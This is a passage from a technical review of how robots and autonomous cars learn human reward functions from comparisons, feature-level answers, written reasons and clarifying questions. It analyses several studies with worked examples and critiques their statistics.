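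Basu, Bıyık and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that legal driving is a small part of all possible driving, so most questions went into finding that part and few were left for distinguishing moods within it. The second is that a simulator may not make anyone angry enough to drive differently. Both are plausible, and the simulations support the first, because even there the switching weights took hundreds of queries to learn. The common starting belief may also have kept each person's two sets of weights close together. The study therefore provides no good evidence that passengers have two moods, but it does not rule that out.

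More importantly, it did not test the paper's central claim, that weights which change with the situation match people's preferences better than fixed ones. It compared the two-mood car only with degraded versions of itself, not with a car that learned a single set of weights from the same people.

A related experiment in Bıyık's thesis shows that a robot can learn two reward functions from people in a reasonable time if the functions are different enough. The 24 participants ranked sets of six trajectories of a simulated lunar lander. Before each ranking, they were told either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, and the learning program was not given the instruction. When the sets were chosen by information gain, the program predicted new rankings as well after nine or ten rankings as it did after 15 rankings of random sets. A ranking of six has 720 possible answers,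 so it can be far more informative than a chained query, which has four. But the instructions told people what to want, so the experiment does not show whether an ordinary passenger's goals change in this way.

Asking which feature decided a choice might also help detect a passenger's mood, because calm and rushed passengers can choose the same trajectory for different reasons. No robot study seems to have combined feature questions with mood detection.

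### Asking which feature matters most, then comparing within it

The name "hierarchical" suggests a design that reverses the order of the rich query. The robot would first ask the passenger which feature matters most, then show two trajectories that differ in that feature. No robot experiment seems to have tried this, but the choice model can be used to work out what one would yield.

Suppose the passenger names feature i, and the robot finds two trajectories that are identical in every other feature. All the other differences are zero, so the difference in reward is θᵢΔᵢ, and the probability of choosing A is

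P(A | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θᵢ Δᵢ))

The formula contains no other weight. If people never make mistakes, the answer shows only whether θᵢ is positive or negative, that is, whether the passenger wants more or less of the feature.

Three invented passengers show what this leaves out. All of them care most about distance to other cars, but they differ in how much they care about speed. In the last two rows, they choose whether to hang back behind a truck. Hanging back gains 1 in distance and loses 1.5 in speed. The rationality coefficient is 2.

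| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on distance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on speed | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Feature that matters most | Distance | Distance | Distance |
| Probability of choosing the larger gap when only distance differs, by 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reward gained by hanging back | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Probability of choosing to hang back | 75% | 55% | 40% |

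In the feature-first design, all three passengers give the same answers, so the robot cannot tell that the third wants to close the gap. An ordinary comparison that sets distance against speed at least gives different probabilities for their answers.

Sometimes a robot learns little even from asking which direction a person prefers within a feature. In the 2019 user study, all ten people had similar weights on speed and on closeness to other cars. They wanted to travel fast and keep away from traffic, and a robot that knew this could predict the answer to nearly every comparison within those two features. Participants varied much more in where they wanted the car on the road, for example how close to the lane centre. Asking about direction would be worthwhile there, though people might be less likely to name lane position as what matters most to them.

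People's mistakes give the robot a little more information. A passenger with a weight of 0.9 on distance chooses the larger gap 86% of the time when the difference is 1, and one with a weight of 0.4 does so 69% of the time. The robot could therefore estimate the size of a weight from how consistently a person answers. It would need about 30 answers on average to favour the correct weight over the other by ten to one. It would also need to know β, or it could mistake a careful person for one who cares more about distance.

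The opening question gives the robot more information than the comparison does. With seven features, the two answers together provide at most 3.8 bits, the same maximum as a rich query. But the robot can learn what matters most to a person only once, whereas a decisive-feature question can get a new answer for each new pair of trajectories.

The robot could also ask for the direction of each of the seven features, which makes eight questions including the opening one. If the answers are correct, they rule out all but 1/896 of the possible weights, or about 0.1%. The remaining 0.1% still includes both a passenger who cares only about distance and one who cares equally about all seven features. Their weights point in directions 68 degrees apart, and they would want their cars to drive very differently. *Asking Smarter Questions* reports a similar problem in simulation, where answers about one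 feature gave no information about its balance with the others.

A better version would measure the other features against the named one. If distance has the largest weight and the robot already knows all the directions, the weight on speed must be between 0% and 100% of the weight on distance. The robot can show a pair in which one car gains 1 in distance and the other gains 2 in speed. The person's choice shows whether speed is worth more or less than half as much as distance, and the next pair can halve the remaining range. Three correct answers reduce the range to an eighth, so 18 comparisons would do the same for all six other features. This is still hierarchical, but it always compares the main feature with another one instead of asking about it alone.

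The original design makes more sense if the passenger's reward is not a simple weighted sum. Many people have an ideal speed and dislike anything much slower or faster, and comparing trajectories that differ only in speed could find that ideal. But such pairs are hard to produce in traffic, because a car that drives faster behind a truck also gets closer to it.

### Rankings instead of trade-offs

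Within-feature comparisons would be enough if the most important feature always decided the choice and the others only broke ties. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds on this assumption. An expert ranks a set of measurements by importance, once. A program then compares two trajectories by the top measurement and moves on to the next only if they are nearly equal. It discards pairs that are nearly equal on every measurement. A neural network learns a reward function from the program's choices, and nobody has to look at the pairs.

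"Nearly equal" means the two values differ by no more than the measurement's standard deviation. If the values follow a bell curve, about half of all pairs are nearly equal, so the lower-ranked measurements still matter a good deal. In a simulation of four traffic lights, the method ranked queue length first and waiting time second. It outperformed a weighted sum whose weights shrank steadily down the ranking, and even training on the reward the researchers used for scoring. It also beat weighted sums in simulated robot control, where the order of importance was not obvious.

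These results show that a ranking can be a good way for an engineer to specify a task. They provide little evidence about passengers, because the method never had to match an individual's taste. Applied to the three passengers above, it would stay behind the truck for all of them whenever the difference in distance was large enough, however much slower that was. The rule can also produce circular preferences. Suppose three cars keep distances of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, their speeds are 3, 1.5 and 0, and differences of up to 1 count as ties. The first car beats the second on speed, the second beats the third on speed, and the third beats the first on distance. No reward function can reproduce all three choices, so the neural network will get at least one wrong.

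*Physical Interaction as Communication (2021)* also focuses on one feature at a time, but without asking questions. When a person pushes the robot as it moves, the robot infers which feature they most probably wanted to change and updates only that feature's weight. People's pushes are imprecise and often change other features by accident, so updating one weight at a time protects the robot from learning changes the person didn't intend. The person can correct a different feature a moment later.

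A push can also reveal something about trade-offs that a comparison within one feature does not. If the robot is following the best path under its current weights, that path is a compromise between distance from obstacles and the other features. Someone who pushes the robot farther from an obstacle shows that the weight on distance is too low.

### Three questions before the first example

The closest thing to a tested feature-first method comes from research on robots that learn concepts. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, define a concept as a function that gives each situation a value between 0 and 1, such as how near a mug is to a can or how upright the mug is. The robot can then move objects to make that value as high as possible. Maya Cakmak, who had studied the questions the robot Simon asked, co-wrote the paper.

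In use, the robot's depth camera records objects as clouds of points, and learning a concept directly from these takes thousands of labelled examples. During training, a simulator also provides each object's position, orientation and bounding box, the smallest box that contains it. With a person's help, the robot learns a simple version of the concept from this information. It then uses the simple version to label 80,000 simulated scenes, and uses those scenes to train the version that works with the camera.

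Even the simulator's information contains a lot that a given concept does not need. The robot asks three questions to find out what it can ignore:

| Question | What the answer can remove |
|---|---|
| Does the concept concern a single object? | All information about the other object |
| Does it depend on the objects' absolute poses or their relative one? | Whichever description is not needed |
| Do the objects' sizes matter? | The bounding boxes |

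For "upright", the robot can ignore the second object. Like Simon's questions, these ask whether something matters to the concept at all, not which feature decided a choice.

Bobu and colleagues tested the questions on nine concepts: two versions of "above", "near", "upright", two kinds of alignment, "forward", "front" and "top". In one condition, the program labelled random scenes as positive or negative. In another, it imitated a person choosing equal numbers of positive and negative examples. They ran each condition with and without the three questions, using 100 to 1,000 examples, and measured how often the simple concept classified new scenes correctly.

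The questions made learning considerably faster for all nine concepts, with both kinds of examples. With chosen examples and the three questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 to 300 examples. Chosen examples helped most for concepts that random scenes rarely illustrate. For seven of the nine, there were only about eight positive examples for every 100 negative ones. An expert could label 100 scenes in two minutes but needed ten minutes to set up 100 chosen examples. Answering the three questions took almost no time by comparison.

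The researchers then combined the three questions with labels that the robot selected actively. Most of the resulting camera-based concepts were right about at least 80% of test scenes after 500 labels. A robot that learned directly from the point clouds did no better than chance on six of the nine concepts. This gap is larger than the one in the earlier test with and without the questions, but only the earlier test isolates the questions' effect, because the two robots here also differed in how they learned.

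In all of these comparisons, a program that knew the true concept, rather than a person, supplied the labels and, in effect, the answers to the three questions. Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test concepts taught by real people. When they flipped some labels at random, learning withstood error rates of up to about 10%. They did not test wrong answers to the questions, which could do more harm. For example, one version of "above" depends on how far the two bounding boxes overlap when seen from overhead. If the person wrongly says that size does not matter, the robot deletes the boxes, and later labels cannot bring them back. A softer rule would make the robot rely less on the boxes without removing them, much as Raghavan and colleagues' classifier gave extra weight to marked words and kept the rest.

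The researchers also tested the camera-based concepts on a real robot arm. A user picked a concept and two objects, and the arm moved one object to a position that fit the concept. The system found good positions for objects it had never seen, but it could fail when something hid a large part of an object, and the arm sometimes knocked the moved object into the other one. The demonstration used finished concepts and did not test how easily a person could teach them.

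Asking about features first helps by removing the irrelevant ones, so it only helps if there are some to remove. The driving studies used five or seven features that the researchers had already picked because they matter to drivers, and most passengers would say that each one matters to them. A car with fifty candidate features could benefit more, since a few early questions could remove most of them before the passenger watched any clips. The car would still have to learn how the remaining features trade off against one another.

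## Asking about each feature and using what people leave out, 2024

A rich query asks people to name one feature per pair of trajectories. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Andi Peng, Yuying Sun, Tianmin Shu and David Abel ask people to compare two options, say which option's value they prefer for each feature, and describe in their own words which features mattered for the choice. They presented the paper in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference. In linguistics, "pragmatic" refers to what listeners infer beyond the literal words, and here the program draws conclusions from the features a person leaves out. The researchers cite the rich query of Basu and colleagues, but they tested their method on mushrooms and flights, not on robots.

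### One answer for each feature

The reward is again a weighted sum, except that the program also learns a score for each value of a feature, such as how good a green mushroom is compared with a red one. If aⱼ is the value of feature j in option a, and rⱼ(aⱼ) is the score of that value, the reward is

R(a) = Σⱼ θⱼ rⱼ(aⱼ)

The program looks for the scores and weights that minimise a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the answers people gave. If someone prefers option a to option b, the loss for that comparison is

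L₁ = −log [exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b)))]

The expression in brackets is the usual logistic curve with a rationality coefficient of 1. If the person also prefers the value aⱼ to the value bⱼ, the loss for that answer has the same form, with scores in place of rewards:

L₂ = −log [exp(rⱼ(aⱼ)) / (exp(rⱼ(aⱼ)) + exp(rⱼ(bⱼ)))]

The program adds up L₁ over all comparisons and L₂ over all feature answers, and minimises a weighted sum of the two totals:

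L = (1 − w) L₁ + w L₂

The researchers write w as β, but this β is unrelated to the rationality coefficient. They tried several values and found that 0.5 worked best.

The weight θⱼ does not appear in L₂, so the program learns which feature values a person likes from the feature answers but has to learn how the features trade off from the comparisons. The two invented passengers from the beginning, who chose to stay behind a slower car, give all the same answers. Both prefer the speed of the overtaking car, and the distance and lane position of the car that stays behind. The robot therefore still cannot distinguish the one who cares about distance from the one who cares about the lane.

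### Swapping what people did not mention

The description can distinguish these two passengers. The program assumes that a feature the person does not mention was irrelevant to the choice. If so, the person would still prefer A after A and B swapped values for that feature. The program makes these swaps to create new pairs and gives each one the original pair's label.

It does this for every combination of unmentioned features, so k unmentioned features produce up to 2ᵏ − 1 new pairs. If a mushroom has six features and the person mentions one, a single comparison yields up to 31 new pairs.

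Suppose the first passenger mentions only distance. One of the new pairs swaps the lane values, so the car that keeps its distance now has the worse lane position. The label created for this pair still marks that car as preferred. This is correct for the first passenger, who prefers it by 0.20, but the second passenger would prefer the other car by 0.76. With a rationality coefficient of 2, the label raises the probability that the person answering is the first passenger from 50% to 77%.

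The researchers considered letting unmentioned features take any possible value. That would treat those features as irrelevant in general, whereas swapping assumes only that they were irrelevant to this pair. The team chose swapping because it is more cautious.

A robot that scores trajectories with a weighted sum of features could use the rule easily, because the swapped pair only has to be a list of numbers. A neural network that judges video would need clips of the swapped trajectories, and a car may not be able to drive with one trajectory's speed and the other's distance from traffic. The researchers mention a similar difficulty with text, where a program cannot easily swap a property such as toxicity between two passages.

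### When the created labels are wrong

The swap rule treats an unnamed feature as if it contributed nothing, but in the 2018 answer model, being unnamed only means that it contributed less than the named one. Suppose three features contribute 3, 2 and 2 to a person's preference for A. The person prefers A by 7 and names the first feature as the most responsible. If A and B swap their values for the other two, those contributions change sign and the total becomes 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. The person would now prefer B, but the created label is still A.

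This error cannot occur with only two features. Let the contributions be c₁ and c₂, and suppose the person chooses A and names the first feature because its contribution is larger in size. The larger contribution determines the sign of the total, so c₁ must be positive. Swapping the second feature gives c₁ − c₂, which is at worst a tie because c₂ is no larger than c₁. The researchers illustrate their rule with a two-feature example, so the problem does not appear there.

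With more features, every created label is certain to be right only if the named feature contributes more than all the others combined. The 2018 model guarantees only that the named feature contributes at least as much as each of the others. In the next table, the named feature always contributes 3 and each other feature contributes 2.

| Number of features | Created pairs | Pairs with a wrong label |
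|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6, as in the mushroom task | 31 | 6 |
| 7, as in the 2018 driving studies | 63 | 22 |

If all the features favour the chosen option and their contributions are equally likely to have any size up to the same maximum, the chance that the largest of n contributions exceeds the sum of the others is 1/(n − 1)!. That chance is 1/2 for three features and 1/120 for six, so a person who names only the most important of six features would almost always cause at least one wrong label.

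Wrong labels make the program underestimate how much the unnamed features matter to the person. A passenger who names distance but also cares a lot about speed could get a car that gives speed almost no weight. The program adds the created pairs to the same data set as the real ones, so one answer can count up to 32 times. If the person's choice was a mistake, the program copies the mistake too.

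The feature answers show which swaps keep the label correct. If the person prefers B's speed, giving it to A only makes A better, so the label must still be right. But the program learns nothing new from such a pair, because its label follows from answers the person has already given. Only swaps that take an advantage away from A are useful, and those swaps can make the label wrong.

People can reduce the risk by mentioning more features, which the question in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* allows. If three features contribute 3, 2 and 2 in favor of A, and someone mentions the 3 and one of the 2s, only one feature is left to swap and A still wins by 3. The rule would be much riskier with the decisive-feature question, which asks for a single feature.

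In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested a strict and a looser reading of what people leave out, using simulated robot arms. Their program splits each trajectory's reward into a part the stated reason explains and a remainder. The strict version pushes the remainder to be equal for both trajectories, which is close to what the swap rule assumes. The looser version lets the remainder differ, but by less than the explained part does.

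The strict version did better when only size was meant to matter in choosing between two cubes. After training on two tasks, it ranked 82% of test pairs correctly in a picking task where the cubes' colours had changed, against 63% for the looser version. The looser version did better in two pushing tasks with misleading background colours, by 79% to 71% and 90% to 76%. In the pushing tasks, a program picked the reasons at random, favouring features that contributed more to the choice. Features not named as the reason could therefore also affect the choice, as in the 2018 model.

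This is some evidence that the strict reading can hurt performance, although it did slightly better, 66% against 63%, on another task with reasons drawn in the same way. No people took part in these tests. The looser version would also misread contributions of 3, 2 and 2, because it compares the 3 with the sum of the other two, which is 4.

### Mushrooms and flights

Peng, Sun, Shu and Abel first tested their method on simulated mushroom pickers. Each mushroom had six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. The researchers generated six reward functions with weights between −2 and 2. Two of these functions depended on all six features, two on three features, and two on only one.

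The simulated users answered without error in four conditions: comparisons alone, comparisons with feature answers, comparisons with swapped pairs, and all three combined. The researchers trained each model five times and measured how much probability it gave to the truly best mushroom. Models learned fastest from all three combined and slowest from comparisons alone, and the gap was largest when few features mattered.

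The researchers present these results as learning curves and do not say how many comparisons the method saved. As in the 2018 study, a pair counts as one example however many answers it requires, which here is seven choices and a description. The feature questions also become repetitive, since six features with three values each allow only 18 different questions. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so questions about a car's driving would not run out as quickly, though most would still only confirm that a passenger likes more space.

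The simulation could not reveal the problem with the swap rule. The simulated users named the features that had a weight in the reward function, so the unmentioned ones had no effect on the reward and every created label was correct. The researchers also report that descriptions helped when all six features mattered, but it is unclear why, since users who name all six leave nothing to swap. Some of the random weights may have been zero, which would have made those features irrelevant.

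The second test used flight descriptions that real people had written for an earlier study. Those people had received a reward function and described the best of three flights, for example "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". The eight features included price, number of stops and four airlines. The researchers turned each choice of three into two comparisons and had the language model GPT-4 decide which features each description mentioned. Over 20 reward functions, the full method again learned faster than comparisons alone, and the researchers again report the results only as curves.

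The descriptions covered a whole reward function, so they show which features matter in general, not which one decided a particular choice. That suits the swap rule, because a feature with no weight really is irrelevant. But if GPT-4 misses a feature, the program swaps that feature as if the person did not care about it.

No robot study seems to have tried the swap rule. The closest test on robots is a baseline that Hwang and colleagues adapted from the feature-level loss, without swapped pairs. In the picking task, it ranked 62% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the 60% from comparisons alone.

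### Effort in the mushroom study

The researchers then recruited 36 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Twelve answered only comparisons, twelve also answered a question about every feature, and twelve did both and also described the important features. Each person answered 30 queries, five for each of the six reward functions. The researchers taught participants to read a reward function and calculate how tasty each mushroom was under it, so participants did not choose by their own taste.

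Models trained on these answers gave results similar to those in the simulations, so people could use the method well enough for the models to learn from it. The researchers measured effort by total time on the task and by asking people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how hard it was to choose the best mushroom, how accurately they could communicate it, how easy it was to describe their preferences, and how frustrated they were.

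The table compares the two larger kinds of query with comparisons alone.

| Was it worse than comparisons alone? | Comparisons and feature questions | Comparisons, feature questions and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to describe preferences | Yes (p = .02) | Not significantly (p = .43) |
| More frustrating | Yes (p = .01) | Not significantly (p = .19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = .03) | Not significantly (p = .41) |

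Neither group differed significantly from the comparison group in how accurately they felt they could communicate (p = .08 and .77). The researchers do not report the result for how hard it was to choose.

They conclude that the full method does not significantly increase effort. The test supports this, but it is weak evidence that effort is unchanged, because groups of 12 can only reveal large differences. If the full method raised effort by half a standard deviation, a study of this size would miss it about two times in three. The result for time is consistent with anything from about three quarters of a standard deviation faster to nearly one standard deviation slower.

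Oddly, only the second group was slower and more frustrated, although according to the study's description the third group did everything the second group did and also wrote descriptions. The researchers think that describing important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. That would make sense if the descriptions had replaced some of the feature questions, but the third group had to do both. Differences between the people in the two small groups could also explain the result.

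The statistics also contain a small inconsistency. The researchers report 11 degrees of freedom, but a comparison of two separate groups of 12 has 22. Some of the p-values fit 22 better, so the 11 may be a mistake in the write-up.

Six extra questions add a lot of time to each pair of mushrooms, because looking at two mushrooms is quick. They add relatively less time to a pair of robot videos, which take longer to watch.

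### Feature-by-feature questions about real robots

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, showed people pairs of videos of robot arms and asked which video was better on each feature. People could name the features themselves, such as speed, carefulness or hygiene. For a task in which the robot puts toast on a plate, people gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs, or about five per pair, under 41 different labels.

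Training uses the same kind of loss that the mushroom study used for feature answers, but it does not use overall comparisons. A neural network takes a trajectory and the name of a feature and returns a score for that feature. The robot learns what trajectories with different scores look like, and someone then has to set the scores it should aim for. The robot therefore never has to learn how a person trades speed against care.

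On four tasks with a real arm, including folding shorts and laying a table, the new method beat the next best one by 38 percentage points on average, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The simulated tasks included a control that the 2018 study lacked. One version of the comparison-only method received as many pairs as the new method, and another received as many answers. When the robot had to put two objects into the right containers, the success rate was 73% with equal pairs, 79% with equal answers and 84% with feature-by-feature questions. The difference between the last two is smaller than the margin of error. In a second task, which rewarded speed, feature-by-feature questions were clearly better than either version. More answers can therefore explain only part of the advantage of asking about features.

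Torne and colleagues also report that collecting feature-by-feature answers was about 50% faster per answer than collecting single comparisons, because people watch the videos once and answer several questions. Each pair still takes longer overall. If there are five answers per pair and each takes half as long, a pair would take two and a half times as long as a single comparison.

### Reasons turned into highlights

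In *PREDILECT* (HRI conference, 2024), Simon Holk, Daniel Marta and Iolanda Leite let people explain a choice between robot trajectories in free text. A person watches two short videos of a simulated robot moving through a corridor among people, picks one, and can then write why or leave the box empty.

The method turns the text into training data in three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the text, a short description of the task and a list of features, which were distance to the goal, distance to people and speed. For each feature the person mentioned, it returns whether they thought the robot behaved well and whether the feature was high or low.
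2. A program searches the chosen video for the stretch where that feature was highest or lowest. This stretch becomes a positive or negative highlight.
3. The reward network learns from the comparisons as usual, and two additional terms in the loss are meant to raise its reward for positive highlights and lower it for negative ones.

For example, if someone says they liked the robot's slower pace, GPT-4 should return that low speed was good. The program then marks the slowest part of the video as a positive highlight.

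The method makes no assumption about unmentioned features, so it cannot create the false labels that the swap rule can. If GPT-4 misses a reason, the robot still learns from the comparison. But a highlight can be misleading. If someone writes that the robot did not hit anyone, the program may mark the moment when the robot was farthest from people, perhaps in an empty part of the corridor. The person was probably thinking of the moment when the robot came close and avoided a collision.

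The printed formulas also have the wrong signs. The term for positive highlights is their average discounted reward, and it has a positive factor in the loss, so minimising the loss would lower that reward. The researchers state their aim clearly, so their program presumably used the opposite signs.

They first tested the method on two standard simulated tasks, Reacher, in which an arm reaches for a target, and Cheetah, in which a two-legged figure runs. A program supplied the preferences, 10% of them wrong, and gave the reasons directly as features, without GPT-4. The method learned faster from 200 queries than ordinary preference learning did from 400. On Cheetah, it reached a final total reward of 2,378, while learning from highlights alone reached 635 with 200 queries and 968 with 400. Highlights therefore helped a lot, but only when combined with comparisons. The Cheetah test favored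 the method, though, because the reasons were about forward speed, which is most of what the task rewards.

The researchers recruited 43 people for the user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. One group gave only preferences, and the other could add reasons. Twenty people in each group passed an attention check. Participants imagined that they were the people in the corridor and judged 20 pairs of videos by comfort and by how well the robot reached its goal. Both groups saw the same starting set of pairs, and each gave 400 preferences.

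They then trained one robot per group. The robot trained with reasons settled at a reward just above 0.8, and the other at around 0.6. The researchers do not explain which reward function produced these scores, and they report no statistical test. No participants judged the finished robots, so the study shows less than the 2018 one about whether people would like the result, even though it had more participants. Because the researchers pooled 20 people's answers, the robot learned an average taste rather than any one person's.

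In another run, the researchers used only the reasons about safety. This robot kept a stronger tendency to stay away from people during training, while that tendency gradually weakened in the robot trained on preferences alone. A system that stores reasons can therefore emphasise one of them later, which is impossible with plain comparisons.

The researchers compared GPT-4's reading of the reasons with that of one human:

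| | Agreement with the human | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 85.7% | 11.5% |
| Good or bad | 77.1% | 13.0% |
| High or low | 80.0% | 8.0% |

The agreement figures exactly match 30, 27 and 28 out of 35, so they may be based on only 35 cases. Most of GPT-4's mistakes were about speed, which the researchers link to the conflict between reaching the goal quickly and making people feel safe. Many of its errors were consistent with the task description even when they disagreed with the person. A robot meant to learn individual preferences could therefore attribute to its user a reason that came from its own instructions.

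Holk and colleagues did not report how long the explanations took or how tiring people found them. The best clue is that when people had a preference, they explained it 61% of the time, or roughly 210 times in total. They gave no reason for their other choices, although the selected video stayed on the screen for them to watch again.

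## Robots that tell people which feature to look at, 2026

People can tell a robot which features matter to them through a rich query, a feature-by-feature answer or a written reason. In 2026, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reversed this by having the robot tell people which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on that feature. Earlier work had shown that people learn something about a robot from the questions it asks.

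### What people infer from a robot's questions

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm learning to put away dishes. It knows where to stack them but not how high to carry them. If it chooses questions by information gain alone, it may show one trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and leaves them somewhere else. The answer helps the robot learn about height, but someone watching will think it does not know where the dishes go either.

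The researchers model how people draw such conclusions. They summarise the robot's knowledge as z, which holds the average and the spread (standard deviation) of each feature across the trajectories the robot would choose under its current belief. People expect a question Q to resemble that behaviour:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and spread of the features across the trajectories in the question. Suppose the robot would always stack the dishes correctly and would carry them at an average height of 0.5, with a spread of 0.3. If it shows two trajectories that stack the dishes correctly, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, the match is exact and the exponential is 1. If the higher trajectory leaves the dishes at a distance of 1 from the stack, the exponential falls to 0.61. The robot scores each question by its information gain plus a bonus for making the robot's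 knowledge clear.

In an online survey, 50 people watched short sets of questions that the robot had chosen to be as revealing as possible, and correctly identified which of three preferences it was still unsure about (p < .001). The researchers also ran two studies with a real robot arm and ten people each. In one, participants found questions chosen by information gain plus the bonus easier to answer and more revealing than questions chosen by information gain alone (p < .01), but rated the learned behaviour about the same for both (p = .233).

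In the other study, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. With information gain alone, people answered all twelve questions because they never felt confident enough to stop, but with the bonus they stopped after about six. This is a practical benefit, though ten people is a small sample.

Some participants said they did not know which part of a question to focus on, such as when one trajectory gets the height right and the other stacks the dishes correctly. Habibian and colleagues had expected people to go by whichever mattered more to them. They suggested that a robot should vary one preference at a time when it is asking for information. But the conflict that confused people also makes the question useful, because their choice shows how they trade height against stacking.

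### Naming a feature and asking for new demonstrations

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot name the feature in words. In their main example, a person guides a robot arm to show it how to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop and a bystander. Someone concentrating on keeping the mug upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell from these demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just didn't pay attention to it.

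The method has four steps:

1. The language model GPT-5.2 removes features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.
2. A program measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations that attend to the feature and in others that ignore it, and picks the most probable set of neglected features.
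3. The robot says that it is uncertain about those features and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
4. The learning program assigns a high rationality coefficient to the neglected features in the new demonstrations and a low one to the others. For the original demonstrations, it does the opposite.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm with this method and two others. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. With each method, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the trajectories the robot chose, where 1 is the full range of true reward among the test trajectories.

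| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no further information | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed the trajectory it would currently choose | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the reward differed significantly (p < .001). The gain was small and depended on the separate coefficients in the fourth step. Without them, the reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers used the separate coefficients in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. They argue that using them in the other two conditions would be unjustified, because there is no reason to assume that people in those conditions attended to the neglected feature. Naming the feature therefore helped mainly by changing how the program interpreted the demonstrations.

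People also understood the request in two ways. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the mug as far away as possible, while others showed a safe working distance and ended up closer than before. The spread of participants' average distances rose from 0.062 without the request to 0.137 with it. Both readings are sensible, but they change the learned weight in opposite directions. A comparison reduces this problem because people only choose between trajectories the robot has already produced.

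### Editing the starting belief

In October 2026, the same researchers replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons in *Asking Smarter Questions*. The robot still starts from ordinary demonstrations and works out which features people taught well, which they taught poorly and which are irrelevant. It uses this to adjust its starting belief and to tell people which feature to look at.

The demonstrations give the robot a belief about the weights, which a program summarises as a bell curve in several dimensions, with an average and a degree of certainty for each weight. It then edits the curve:

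| Features | Average weight | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned from the demonstrations |
| Poorly taught | 0 | None, so all allowed values are equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | 0 | Up to about that of a typical well-taught feature |

The program asks GPT-5.2 ten times whether each feature is relevant. If eight of the ten answers are "irrelevant," the program holds that feature's weight near zero with 80% of full strength.

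The edits are useful because careless demonstrations can mislead a robot as well as leave it uncertain. If someone happened to pass close to the laptop several times, the robot may infer that they want the mug near the laptop, and the first few comparisons are then used to correct that mistake. After the edits, most of the uncertainty concerns the poorly taught features, so selecting pairs by ordinary information gain tends to produce pairs that differ in those features.

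### A separate coefficient for each feature

The robot can also name the poorly taught feature before each comparison and add, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." To interpret the answer, the learning program needs a model of someone who follows that instruction. It replaces the single rationality coefficient of the usual comparison model with one for each feature:

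P(A | θ, q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ Δᵢ))

where Δᵢ is the difference in feature i between A and B. If all the βᵢ are equal, this is the usual logistic curve. When the robot names a feature, the program keeps βᵢ at its normal value for that feature and sets it to zero for all the others. The model then assumes that people choose as if the other features did not exist.

Suppose trajectory A keeps the mug 1 unit farther from the bystander than trajectory B does, but 1 unit closer to the laptop. A hypothetical user puts a weight of 0.5 on distance to the bystander and 0.7 on distance to the laptop, and the normal coefficient is 2.

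| | The user weighs both features | The user looks only at the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in the formula | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| Probability of choosing A | 40% | 73% |

A user with the same weights gives different answers depending on where they look. The robot can therefore learn the wrong weight if it tells the user to look at the bystander but the user weighs both features anyway. Suppose the robot is deciding whether the weight on distance to the bystander is 0.5 or −0.5. In ten such pairs, the user would choose B about six times and A four times. Under the model, these answers favour −0.5 by about seven to one, so the robot would infer that the user wants hot coffee carried near people.

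The formula may also make the instruction harder to follow. With the other coefficients at zero, differences in the other features do not affect a pair's information gain. The robot could therefore tell people to look only at the bystander while showing them a pair in which one trajectory almost touches the laptop. Without the instruction, such a pair would have low information gain, because the robot could predict that almost everyone would reject that trajectory.

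### Simulated gains in the first few questions

The researchers first tested the method with simulated people in two tabletop scenes. In one, a robot arm carried a coffee cup, and in the other, it carried a pointed utensil near a stove, a person and an overhead rack. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, such as the distance to a sponge. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the relevant features, then answered comparison questions.

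There were ten ways to choose the neglected features in each of the two scenes, and the researchers repeated each of the 20 configurations five times. They measured the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that ranked highest under the learned weights, again relative to the range of possible rewards. The baseline was standard active learning, which chose comparisons by information gain but started from the unedited belief.

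| Simulated result | Advantage of the edited belief |
|---|---|
| After 5 questions, average of all configurations | 13.0% |
| After 10 questions, average of all configurations | 11.3% |
| Largest gap in any configuration, after 4 questions | 30.8% |

The largest gap occurred when the demonstrations had ignored both the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed. That gap is probably partly due to chance, because it is the highest of many results, each averaged over only five runs. The average gains are a better guide to what a user could expect. They are still useful, since the simulated people answered the same number of comparisons with both methods and received no instructions.

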